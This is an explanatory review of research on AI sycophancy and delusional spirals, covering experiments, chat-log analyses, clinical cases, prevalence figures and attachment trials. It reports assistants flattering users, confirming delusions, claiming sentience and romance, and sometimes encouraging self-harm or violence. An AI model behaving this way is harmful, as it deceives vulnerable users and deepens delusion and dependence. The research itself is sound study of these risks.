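An experiment tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a GPT-5.1 chatbot gave another sequence. Most people begin with a narrower guess, such as "increases by 2", and a sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule.

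| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

Default GPT-5.1 did as badly as a chatbot instructed to confirm every guess, and it raised people's confidence by a comparable amount. This supports the main conclusion of both models, that true but selected examples can make people surer without making them more accurate. But the gap between confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% and 14.1%) could be due to chance. Random sequences helped most, probably because they rule out many wrong guesses at once. By contrast, a sequence such as 2-8-14 contradicts "increases by 2" but is still consistent with "increases in equal steps".

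### A large experiment that found the opposite

The strongest evidence against a general spiral comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the choice with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. After the chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, and more accurate on questions with a right answer. If agreement pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, they should have ended up further apart. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

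The study explains this with a model in which users expect some flattery and discount it, keeping the useful information. Only flattery beyond what they expect should then mislead them. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often. Most of the convergence also disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, though choices did not move further apart than without a chat.

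Confidence behaved differently from choices. The more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap between the two sides' confidence in their original leanings by 0.12 standard deviations, while the ordinary one narrowed it slightly. Confidence is closer than choices to what the Chandra model tracks, so flattery beyond the usual level seems to affect belief as predicted, even after three minutes.

The average result is also compatible with rare spirals. In the model, a truthful assistant that always flatters leads about 15% of users to the false belief and nearly all the rest to the truth, so an experiment that measured only average accuracy would show an improvement. The participants also received only four or five replies per task, too few to build the lead of twelve that a spiral requires. The experiment is good evidence about ordinary advice but provides little evidence about someone who returns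 to one idea for weeks.

### How often assistants flatter, and whether the rate is fixed

Chandra and colleagues put the real value of π at roughly 50% to 70%, based on a study of leading models by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report that models in that study behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Which rate is used for π matters because, in the Chandra model, an assistant that may invent facts has a tipping point only if π is above about 17%, and a truthful one only if it is above about 42%. Below those levels, misleading reports never become the majority, but flattery still slows the user's return to the truth, which is why the simulations found some effect at 10%.

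π is unlikely to stay constant throughout a conversation. Jain and colleagues found that a long context alone made some models more agreeable. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes an extension by Gallacher in which the assistant becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. A user who tried to learn π from the first twenty replies would then underestimate its later value.

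In a theoretical paper, *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show that whether checking the assistant's answers lowers π depends on which answers people check. They consider a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to a user who can't judge this directly. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best with a model that shifts some answers toward what she already believes, even if she places no value on agreement. If she checks both equally often, it does best with a model that exaggerates in the other direction. Most people probably check surprising answers more often, so sycophancy could persist even if developers stopped training on users' approval.

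### Facts that repeat, and facts that get explained away

The model's assistant draws fresh, independent facts in every round. Real assistants can repeat themselves, and their earlier messages shape their later ones, as Mehta and colleagues found. A rational user who noticed the repetition would count each fact once. If twelve supporting replies all rested on the same five facts, she would stop at 88% confidence instead of passing 99%. A user who didn't notice would count one invented claim, repeated twelve times, as twelve pieces of evidence, and could complete a spiral even if the assistant found or invented nothing new.

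The model also assumes that a fact against the falsehood always lowers the user's belief in it. In one exchange from *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, a user told Grok 4 that a memory of a car had turned out not to be real, and wondered whether something had implanted it as a vision. Grok 4 agreed that it had been implanted and praised the user for seeing this so clearly, so a fact that should have weakened the belief became further confirmation of it.

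## What do chat logs from people with delusional beliefs show?

In the chat logs of 19 people who became delusional while using an assistant, both the user and the assistant were more likely to write delusional messages after either of them had written one. The assistant's own earlier messages contributed most to sustaining the delusion. The logs don't prove that the assistants caused the delusions. In most of the clinical cases so far, an assistant seems to have worsened an illness that was already present or emerging. Such conversations are rare. In one week of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, about one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

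### A delusion shared by two

A delusion is a belief that a person holds firmly despite conflicting evidence. Psychiatrists call it folie à deux when two people share a delusion and keep reinforcing it in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a person and an assistant can get into a similar state through what they call bidirectional belief amplification. The user voices a suspicion and the assistant validates it. The user hears this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, becomes more convinced, and adds a stronger version of the suspicion to the context in later messages. The same process can strengthen a user's belief that the assistant is a friend or is conscious, which makes the assistant's later confirmations more persuasive.

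Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people who form confident beliefs on little evidence, as many people with psychosis do, and for isolated people, who have fewer chances to check their ideas with others. To test the mechanism, they simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. GPT-4o-mini played both a user with some degree of paranoia and a chatbot with one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each side's paranoia raised the other's. This is weak evidence about people, since one model played both parts and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

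The rival view is that technology supplies the content of a delusion without causing it. Psychiatric literature from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires, and nobody thinks such a machine made them ill. Researchers at Columbia University take a position between the two. They told Columbia Magazine that they have no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. But one of them, Ragy Girgis, said that patients have long sunk deeper into delusions by reading things online that affirm them. He suspects that a chatbot's personalised feedback strengthens this effect.

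### How the messages were labelled

Mehta and colleagues tried to distinguish between these accounts using real conversations. They recruited 19 participants through media contacts and a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The participants and their assistants had written a total of 390,447 messages.

A language model classified each message, using the three before it as context. A message counted as delusional if it expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, but jokes, fiction and figures of speech did not count. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the assistants' were delusional.

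The researchers compared the model's labels with the majority view of three human raters. When the model flagged an assistant's message as delusional, most of the raters agreed 75% of the time, and it found 82% of the messages that they considered delusional. For users' messages, the figures were 67% and 80%, so about a third of the flags were false alarms. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, which is unsurprising because it is hard to tell a sincere belief from a metaphor in a conversation about a subject like cosmic consciousness.

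### Impulses that fade

In the statistical model, every delusional message gives a push to later messages, and each push fades. There are four paths: from user to assistant, from assistant to user, and from each side to itself. On each path, the accumulated push z changes whenever the side being influenced writes a message:

z_new = e^(−λ) × (z_old + u)

Here u is the number of delusional messages that have arrived on that path since that side last wrote, and λ is the rate of fading. Half the push disappears after ln 2/λ turns, which is its half-life. A strength β converts z into a change in the log-odds that the message is delusional. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds.

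| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Added to the next message's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 |
| Assistant to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Assistant to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 |

The last column, calculated from the published estimates, is easier to interpret than the strengths. Without fading, a strength of 5.68 would multiply the odds almost 300 times, but every effect fades once before it reaches a reply, and this one fades fastest. For a typical participant, a single delusional message from the user raises the chance that the assistant's reply is delusional from 7% to 21%, while one from the assistant raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from 5% to 8%.

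The user's influence is therefore stronger at first, but the assistant's lasts longer. The two are equal after t turns, where

5.68 × e^(−1.51t) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86t)

t = ln(5.68/1.25)/(1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3

By then each influence adds only about 0.17 to the log-odds, which raises the odds by less than a fifth. Assistants do have the longer-lasting influence, as Mehta and colleagues report, but it becomes the larger one only after both have mostly faded. Summed over all later turns, a delusional message from the user affects the assistant more (1.61) than one from the assistant affects the user (0.92).

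Across all the logs, however, the assistants influenced the users more than the users influenced them, mainly because the assistants wrote more than twice as many delusional messages. At an average moment, the assistants' influence on the users was 0.38, and the users' influence on the assistants was 0.24.

### How a few turns become a long episode

Delusional messages could sustain a delusion for weeks even though the effect of each has a half-life of only two or three turns, because the effects add up when the next message arrives before the last one has faded. The last column gives the chance, calculated from these estimates, that the assistant's reply is still delusional when the user writes an ordinary message after several rounds in which both sides endorsed a delusion.

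| Delusional rounds so far | Chance that the user's next message is delusional | Chance that the assistant returns to the delusion unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 7% |
| 1 | 16% | 21% |
| 3 | 40% | 51% |
| 5 | 56% | 68% |
| 10 | 68% | 82% |

After ten such rounds, if the user changes the subject, the assistant will probably change it back. The chance that the user's next message endorses the delusion also depends partly on the assistant. That chance is 68%, but it would be 46% if the user had endorsed the delusion ten times and the assistant never had. If the estimates reflect real influence, the assistant's endorsements account for the 22-point difference.

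The assistant's influence on itself is the largest of the four paths. On average, it added 1.09 to the log-odds of delusion, compared with 0.39 for the user's influence on themselves. It multiplied the odds by more than seven in about a quarter of the assistants' messages, while the user's self-influence did so in 3% of users' messages. The assistant's self-influence also remained correlated with its earlier level for 17 messages, compared with 10 for the user's self-influence, 9 for the assistant's influence on the user and 4 for the user's influence on the assistant.

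Most of this gap arises because the assistant wrote delusional messages more often than the user did, so it had more delusional text of its own to be consistent with. A difference in how long delusions persist is not the main reason, since the two self-influence half-lives are nearly the same. Over all later turns, a delusional message from the assistant adds about 4.0 to the log-odds that its own messages are delusional, compared with 3.0 for the user. Multiplying these by how often each side wrote such messages gives 1.15 and 0.46, close to the measured averages. Message length may partly explain why the assistant wrote them more often. ChatGPT wrote more than nine-tenths of the words in Allan Brooks's conversation, and a long reply has more room for at least one delusional claim.

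Mehta and colleagues conclude that sycophancy gets too much of the blame for these episodes. They define it as covering only the two paths between user and assistant, and the assistant's consistency with itself outweighs both. Their conclusion depends on that definition, because an assistant that keeps telling the user they are a genius is both being consistent with itself and flattering the user.

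### What the estimates leave open

To test whether influence runs in both directions, Mehta and colleagues removed the path from assistant to user and refitted the model. The reduced model predicted the users' messages much worse, by a margin far too large to be chance (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom).

This shows that the assistant's messages help predict what the user will write next. It is weaker evidence against the view that technology only supplies the content of delusions. If someone who is already ill takes material from television, what they watch will also help predict what they say. The two accounts differ over whether the person would have been just as delusional with some other source, which chat logs cannot show.

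Some of the association could also arise without either side influencing the other. When a conversation turns to time travel, both sides' messages will tend to be flagged as delusional until the subject changes. The labelling may add to the association, because the model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it. A user's "yes, exactly" is delusional only if the assistant has just said something delusional, so the label on one side's message partly depends on what the other side said. This would mostly inflate the estimated influence between the two sides over the first turn or two, where the estimates are largest.

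The labels also record only whether a message endorses a delusion, not how strongly the user believes it. They can show that delusional talk persists and spreads between the user and the assistant, but they can't measure amplification. Someone who repeats the same mild delusion 50 times would look the same as someone whose delusion becomes more extreme each time.

The participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The estimates therefore describe conversations that went wrong, and may not apply to the unknown number in which someone raised an odd idea and dropped it. Ten of the 19 participants mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model is unknown for the other eight. The analysis also leaves out the effect of an assistant's refusals and corrections, so it cannot show whether arguing with a delusional user helps.

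### What the two sides wrote

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same people, looked at what the messages said. The team drew up 28 codes, such as "claims a unique connection with the user", and had a language model apply them. The model's labels matched the majority judgment of human raters 78% of the time. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations supplied most of the text.

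Most of the assistants' messages were sycophantic, although the paper gives the share as above 70% in one place and above 80% in another. In 37.5% of messages, the assistant gave the user or their ideas grand significance, for example by calling an idea the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The assistants often rephrased what the user had said, extended it a little and added that it had great implications. The simplest model of amplification requires replies that go further than the user did, and these real conversations contain them.

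Nine of the 19 logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had AI sentience as a main theme. In all but one log, the assistant claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues point out that romance may prolong a conversation or may develop because the conversation is long.

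Some participants carried the loop from one conversation to the next. One asked the assistant for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it. The assistant told the user that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". The message was in effect a handmade memory profile. Mehta and colleagues' model resets every influence to zero at the start of a conversation, so under that model the pasted text would count as the user's own contribution even though the assistant had written it.

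The assistants responded inconsistently to users in crisis. The researchers manually checked 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The assistant discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* reports that one participant died by suicide. For the 82 messages about violence toward others, the paper gives two figures for how often the assistant encouraged violence, 17% and a third. The 17% figure is probably an error, because it matches the share of cases in which the assistant discouraged violence.

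*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. They had often started with practical tasks, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or working out large theories with the chatbot. Some came to treat it as an intellectual authority, and several decided it was alive. Some publicised their ideas or pursued patents. Participants also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. These accounts agree with the logs but don't independently confirm them, because many of the same people took part in both studies.

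### Cases from the clinic

Clinical records can sometimes show whether a person was ill before the conversations began, which the logs can't. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who clearly was. Doctors had already diagnosed him with a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania was caused by drug use, but whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

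*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports the case that most strongly suggests a larger role for chatbots. A man in his twenties with no history of drug use, and no personal or family history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case shows that a heavy chatbot user can develop such delusions without a known vulnerability. But a first episode of mania often comes at about this age in people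 who have never used a chatbot, and early mania could itself lead someone to talk to one for hours.

A larger study suggests that cases like his are the minority. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose use of a chatbot appeared to have worsened a psychosis. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In six more, the AI had become the subject of the delusion.

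The raters placed none of the 28 patients in the category for people who had built up a harmful story with the chatbot through repeated dialogue, even though such stories are common in the Stanford logs. This is probably because doctors' notes seldom record what the chatbot wrote, so the raters had no way to see it.

For 17 of the 28 patients (61%), this was a first psychotic episode. The figure was 18% among patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly, for instance to find recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness, when a belief may not yet be fixed. This fits the loop hypothesis well, although doctors may also ask new patients more about recent changes in their lives than they ask long-term patients.

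The evidence doesn't yet support "AI psychosis" as a distinct illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, calls it a descriptive term and says existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (JMIR Publications), most of the 97 society members surveyed rejected "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis.

### How common such conversations are

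*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest estimate, based on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-point scale for how much they could distort the user's view of reality. "Severe" meant that the assistant had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

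OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users and messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Clinical records from Vanderbilt and Denmark provide two more figures. For Denmark, Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a search of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients' records found 38 patients whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, mostly by worsening their delusions.

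| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations in which the user seemed to adopt a distortion | 0.048% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages with such signs | 0.01% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | 0.013% |
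| Aarhus University | Psychiatric patients with apparent harm of any kind | 0.07% |

The similarity between the rates is mostly coincidence, although Bergson and colleagues say that theirs converges with OpenAI's. One is a share of conversations, another of users, and another of patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. OpenAI's figure also doesn't measure what ChatGPT contributed, because some of its users would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if they didn't use it.

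All the figures are uncertain and could be too high or too low. OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The hospital figures are probably too low, since they include only cases where a patient mentioned a chatbot and a doctor recorded it. Sharma and colleagues regard 0.048% as a lower bound because they looked at each conversation separately and would miss a belief that the user acted on later. Their ratings are also imprecise. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but one level on the four-point scale is the difference between "moderate" and "severe".

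Small rates still mean many people. At 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues calculate, 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations daily.

Their study also has some evidence on escalation, which the yes-or-no labels in the Stanford logs could not capture. In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality, the distortion increased as the conversation went on, with users bringing in new beliefs and building on each confirmation. The assistant contributed mostly by validating what users already believed, and rarely by outright invention. When users asked for moral verdicts or for decisions about what to do, the pattern usually stayed stable. These descriptions come from summaries that Claude wrote, and the researchers found that such summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

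A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations suggests that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm, including harm to users' values and actions, rose sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued for months, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

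Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They rated conversations well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect advice that users come to regret, but not delusions that users still believe. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 conversations written to invite harmful deference. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common harmful replies were.

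## Does repeated use make people dependent?

A few weeks of regular conversations with a warm or flattering assistant make people slightly more attached to it, but no trial has shown that such use makes ordinary people dependent. The changes are mostly small, around a fifth of a standard deviation or a few points on a 100-point scale. In the largest trial, people's mental health did not improve in a way that would explain the attachment. Heavy users are lonelier on average, but this may be because lonely people use assistants more.

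### Use, reliance, attachment and harm

Time spent with an assistant doesn't show whether a person depends on it. A translator may use one all day because it speeds up the work. Reliance means acting on the assistant's advice or wanting to consult it about problems. Attachment is emotional and appears as sadness or distress when the conversations stop. Harm means the person ends up worse off, for instance because the conversations replaced sleep or time with friends. Dependence requires reliance that continues or grows without matching benefits.

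Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, draw on earlier work that similarly distinguishes frequent use from problematic use, which has negative consequences, is beyond the person's control, or displaces activities they value. They analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier judged likely to be by teenagers. The posters described finding comfort and practising for difficult social situations, but also becoming dependent and having trouble at school. Some felt guilt or grief over a companion they knew to be artificial. The search favoured posts about attachment and overuse, so these accounts can't show how common either is.

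People also become attached to general assistants. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or the companion app Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Users of both products formed deep attachments but denied that the chatbot had real human qualities. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it.

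Addiction research can help assess whether an attachment is healthy. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can separate, as when a smoker craves cigarettes while enjoying them less and less. The warning sign is wanting that grows while pleasure and other benefits decline. Fading pleasure alone isn't alarming, since the early excitement also fades in good human relationships.

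### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. They varied how relationship-seeking a model's replies were. A relationship-seeking reply might express emotion, claim human experiences, share personal details or show interest in the user's life.

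The researchers trained a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that separates relationship-seeking replies from cold, formal ones. If h stands for the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B and v for the vector, the adjusted model works from

h + λv

where λ sets the dose. Kirk and colleagues used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Positive values make the model warmer, negative values make it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged.

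In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a dose and a type of subject, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy. Half used a model with memory of their earlier conversations. In the second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

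The table shows how many points higher, on a 100-point scale, the warm models (positive λ) scored than the cold ones (negative λ) in the main trial.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | 10.3 |
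| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The warm models' advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups. It rose slightly faster with the warm models, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends as liking and wanting diverging.

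Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (0.5) and were lower at 1, perhaps because strong displays of emotion and claims of human experience put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found newer models more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.3, not far from the dose that produced the most attachment.

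The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. On a standard test of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. Participants with a warm model may therefore have been responding partly to flattery, and the trials can't separate the effects of flattery and friendliness.

### Did wanting separate from liking?

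The narrowing of the ratings gap between warm and cold models, from 11 points to 4, is weaker evidence for a separation than it appears. Ratings of the warm models fell only slightly, by 0.17 points a session or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points a session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people rating the cold models higher.

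The measure of wanting has a different problem. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad because their conversations were finished for the week. The conversations resumed on Monday after each of the first three weeks but ended for good after the fourth, and Kirk and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to that last week. Sadness at a permanent ending is a reasonable sign of attachment, but it is weaker evidence that wanting builds up with each week of use.

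Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by the direction of their individual trends and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency. But liking fell in 41% of participants and wanting rose in 68%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would have shown the pattern by chance. The actual figure is lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together. The main analysis also ignored the size of each change, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point could count toward the 23%.

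The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For every 11 people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, one more showed it than among the same number who debated policy with a cold one. Friendliness seems to push a small minority of people toward wanting without liking.

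One test measured behaviour instead of relying on ratings. At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took time and earned no extra pay. About 44% did so. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once, which implies a rate of about 28% for that group. On average, though, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to a warm model than to a cold one. Repeated contact may therefore matter more than warmth for this kind of attachment, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-month or single-session trial.

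### Memory and mental health

Giving the model a memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. It mostly had no effect on attachment either, although people saw a model with memory as slightly more like a friend (3 points). People did notice the memory, rating the AI 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, compared with 33 without it. Without memory, warm models still seemed 13 points more personalised than cold ones, which may be why adding memory made so little difference.

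This is compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding that a memory profile can make an assistant much more sycophantic. They measured how memory changes the assistant's replies, whereas Kirk and colleagues used the steering vector to hold the model's manner steady. If a product's memory makes it more flattering, it could affect users in ways this trial would not detect.

Kirk and colleagues found that people with warm models were in no better health at the end of the month than people with cold ones, which suggests that the attachment did not reflect a real benefit. Emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and well-being, was the same in both groups, and social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations. The margins of error are narrow enough to make a benefit of more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. Warm models improved people's mood by 2.5 points more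 than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

People who talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end of the study than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the model only once, so the conversations probably did not harm them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that spending that time on something else might have done them more good.

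The trial was short, and it also involved little conversation. Twenty sessions of up to ten minutes come to less than three and a half hours. Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, and we can't infer from the trial how use on that scale affects a person.

### One flattering conversation

A single conversation with a sycophantic model can change how people judge themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight rounds, those whose model endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose model disapproved, and half a point less willing to apologise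 or otherwise repair the relationship.

In the other two experiments, people read a single reply while imagining themselves in a dilemma where a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The endorsing reply had a larger effect in these experiments, making participants feel 1.5 to 2 points more in the right. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. People apologised or admitted fault in 50% of letters after an endorsing reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

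Participants also trusted the endorsing model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. This is what the title means by dependence, but intending to return after one conversation is much weaker than dependence as defined here. People would also want to return to an adviser who had given them good advice. The result is still worrying because participants preferred advice that made them less willing to make amends.

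The experiments had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people reacting against criticism instead of being swayed by flattery.

Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said in a Stanford University article (2026) that users know models flatter them, but that knowledge doesn't seem to protect them much. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair", and telling people a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who expects flattery discounts it, but real users may know about flattery in general without recognising it in the reply in front of them.

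### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer and compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. Their five studies had 3,075 participants and all used GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to agree with the user and support their views. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter by default, they made the neutral version by running each reply through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation.

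The first three studies suggest why a flattering AI might compete with friends. When people described a personal problem, those asked about someone close to them valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more than those asked about an AI. After one conversation, participants rated the sycophantic version higher than the neutral one on these two kinds of support, by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations, but did not find its practical advice any better. They also expected to need a little more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem (0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (0.26).

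In the fourth study, the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant at all. Those with an assistant were to have twelve conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use. The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one.

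| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Result with the sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the AI as a source of advice | 0.19 | Smaller |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 | Lower |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No significant difference |
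| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No significant difference |

Even the two significant effects are small. Satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.19 points. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

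Participants' preferences about where to go for advice shifted by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to consult the sycophantic assistant as to consult the people close to them. But the shift appeared early and then persisted. If participants had been growing more dependent, it would have widened from week to week.

The satisfaction result should also be read with some caution, because Ibrahim and colleagues treated it as exploratory. People without an assistant weren't asked about satisfaction, because the question was in the regular surveys during the trial and they completed only the first and last surveys. The comparison therefore can't show whether the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

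Ibrahim and colleagues think that people enjoyed their social lives less because the assistant had raised their standard for being understood. People who used the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic version the gap was 0.13 points. Statistically, the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This fits their explanation, but the researchers did not randomly assign how understood people felt, so something else could have affected both that feeling and satisfaction. They also tested another explanation, that the assistant had turned users against the people they were in conflict with. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more.

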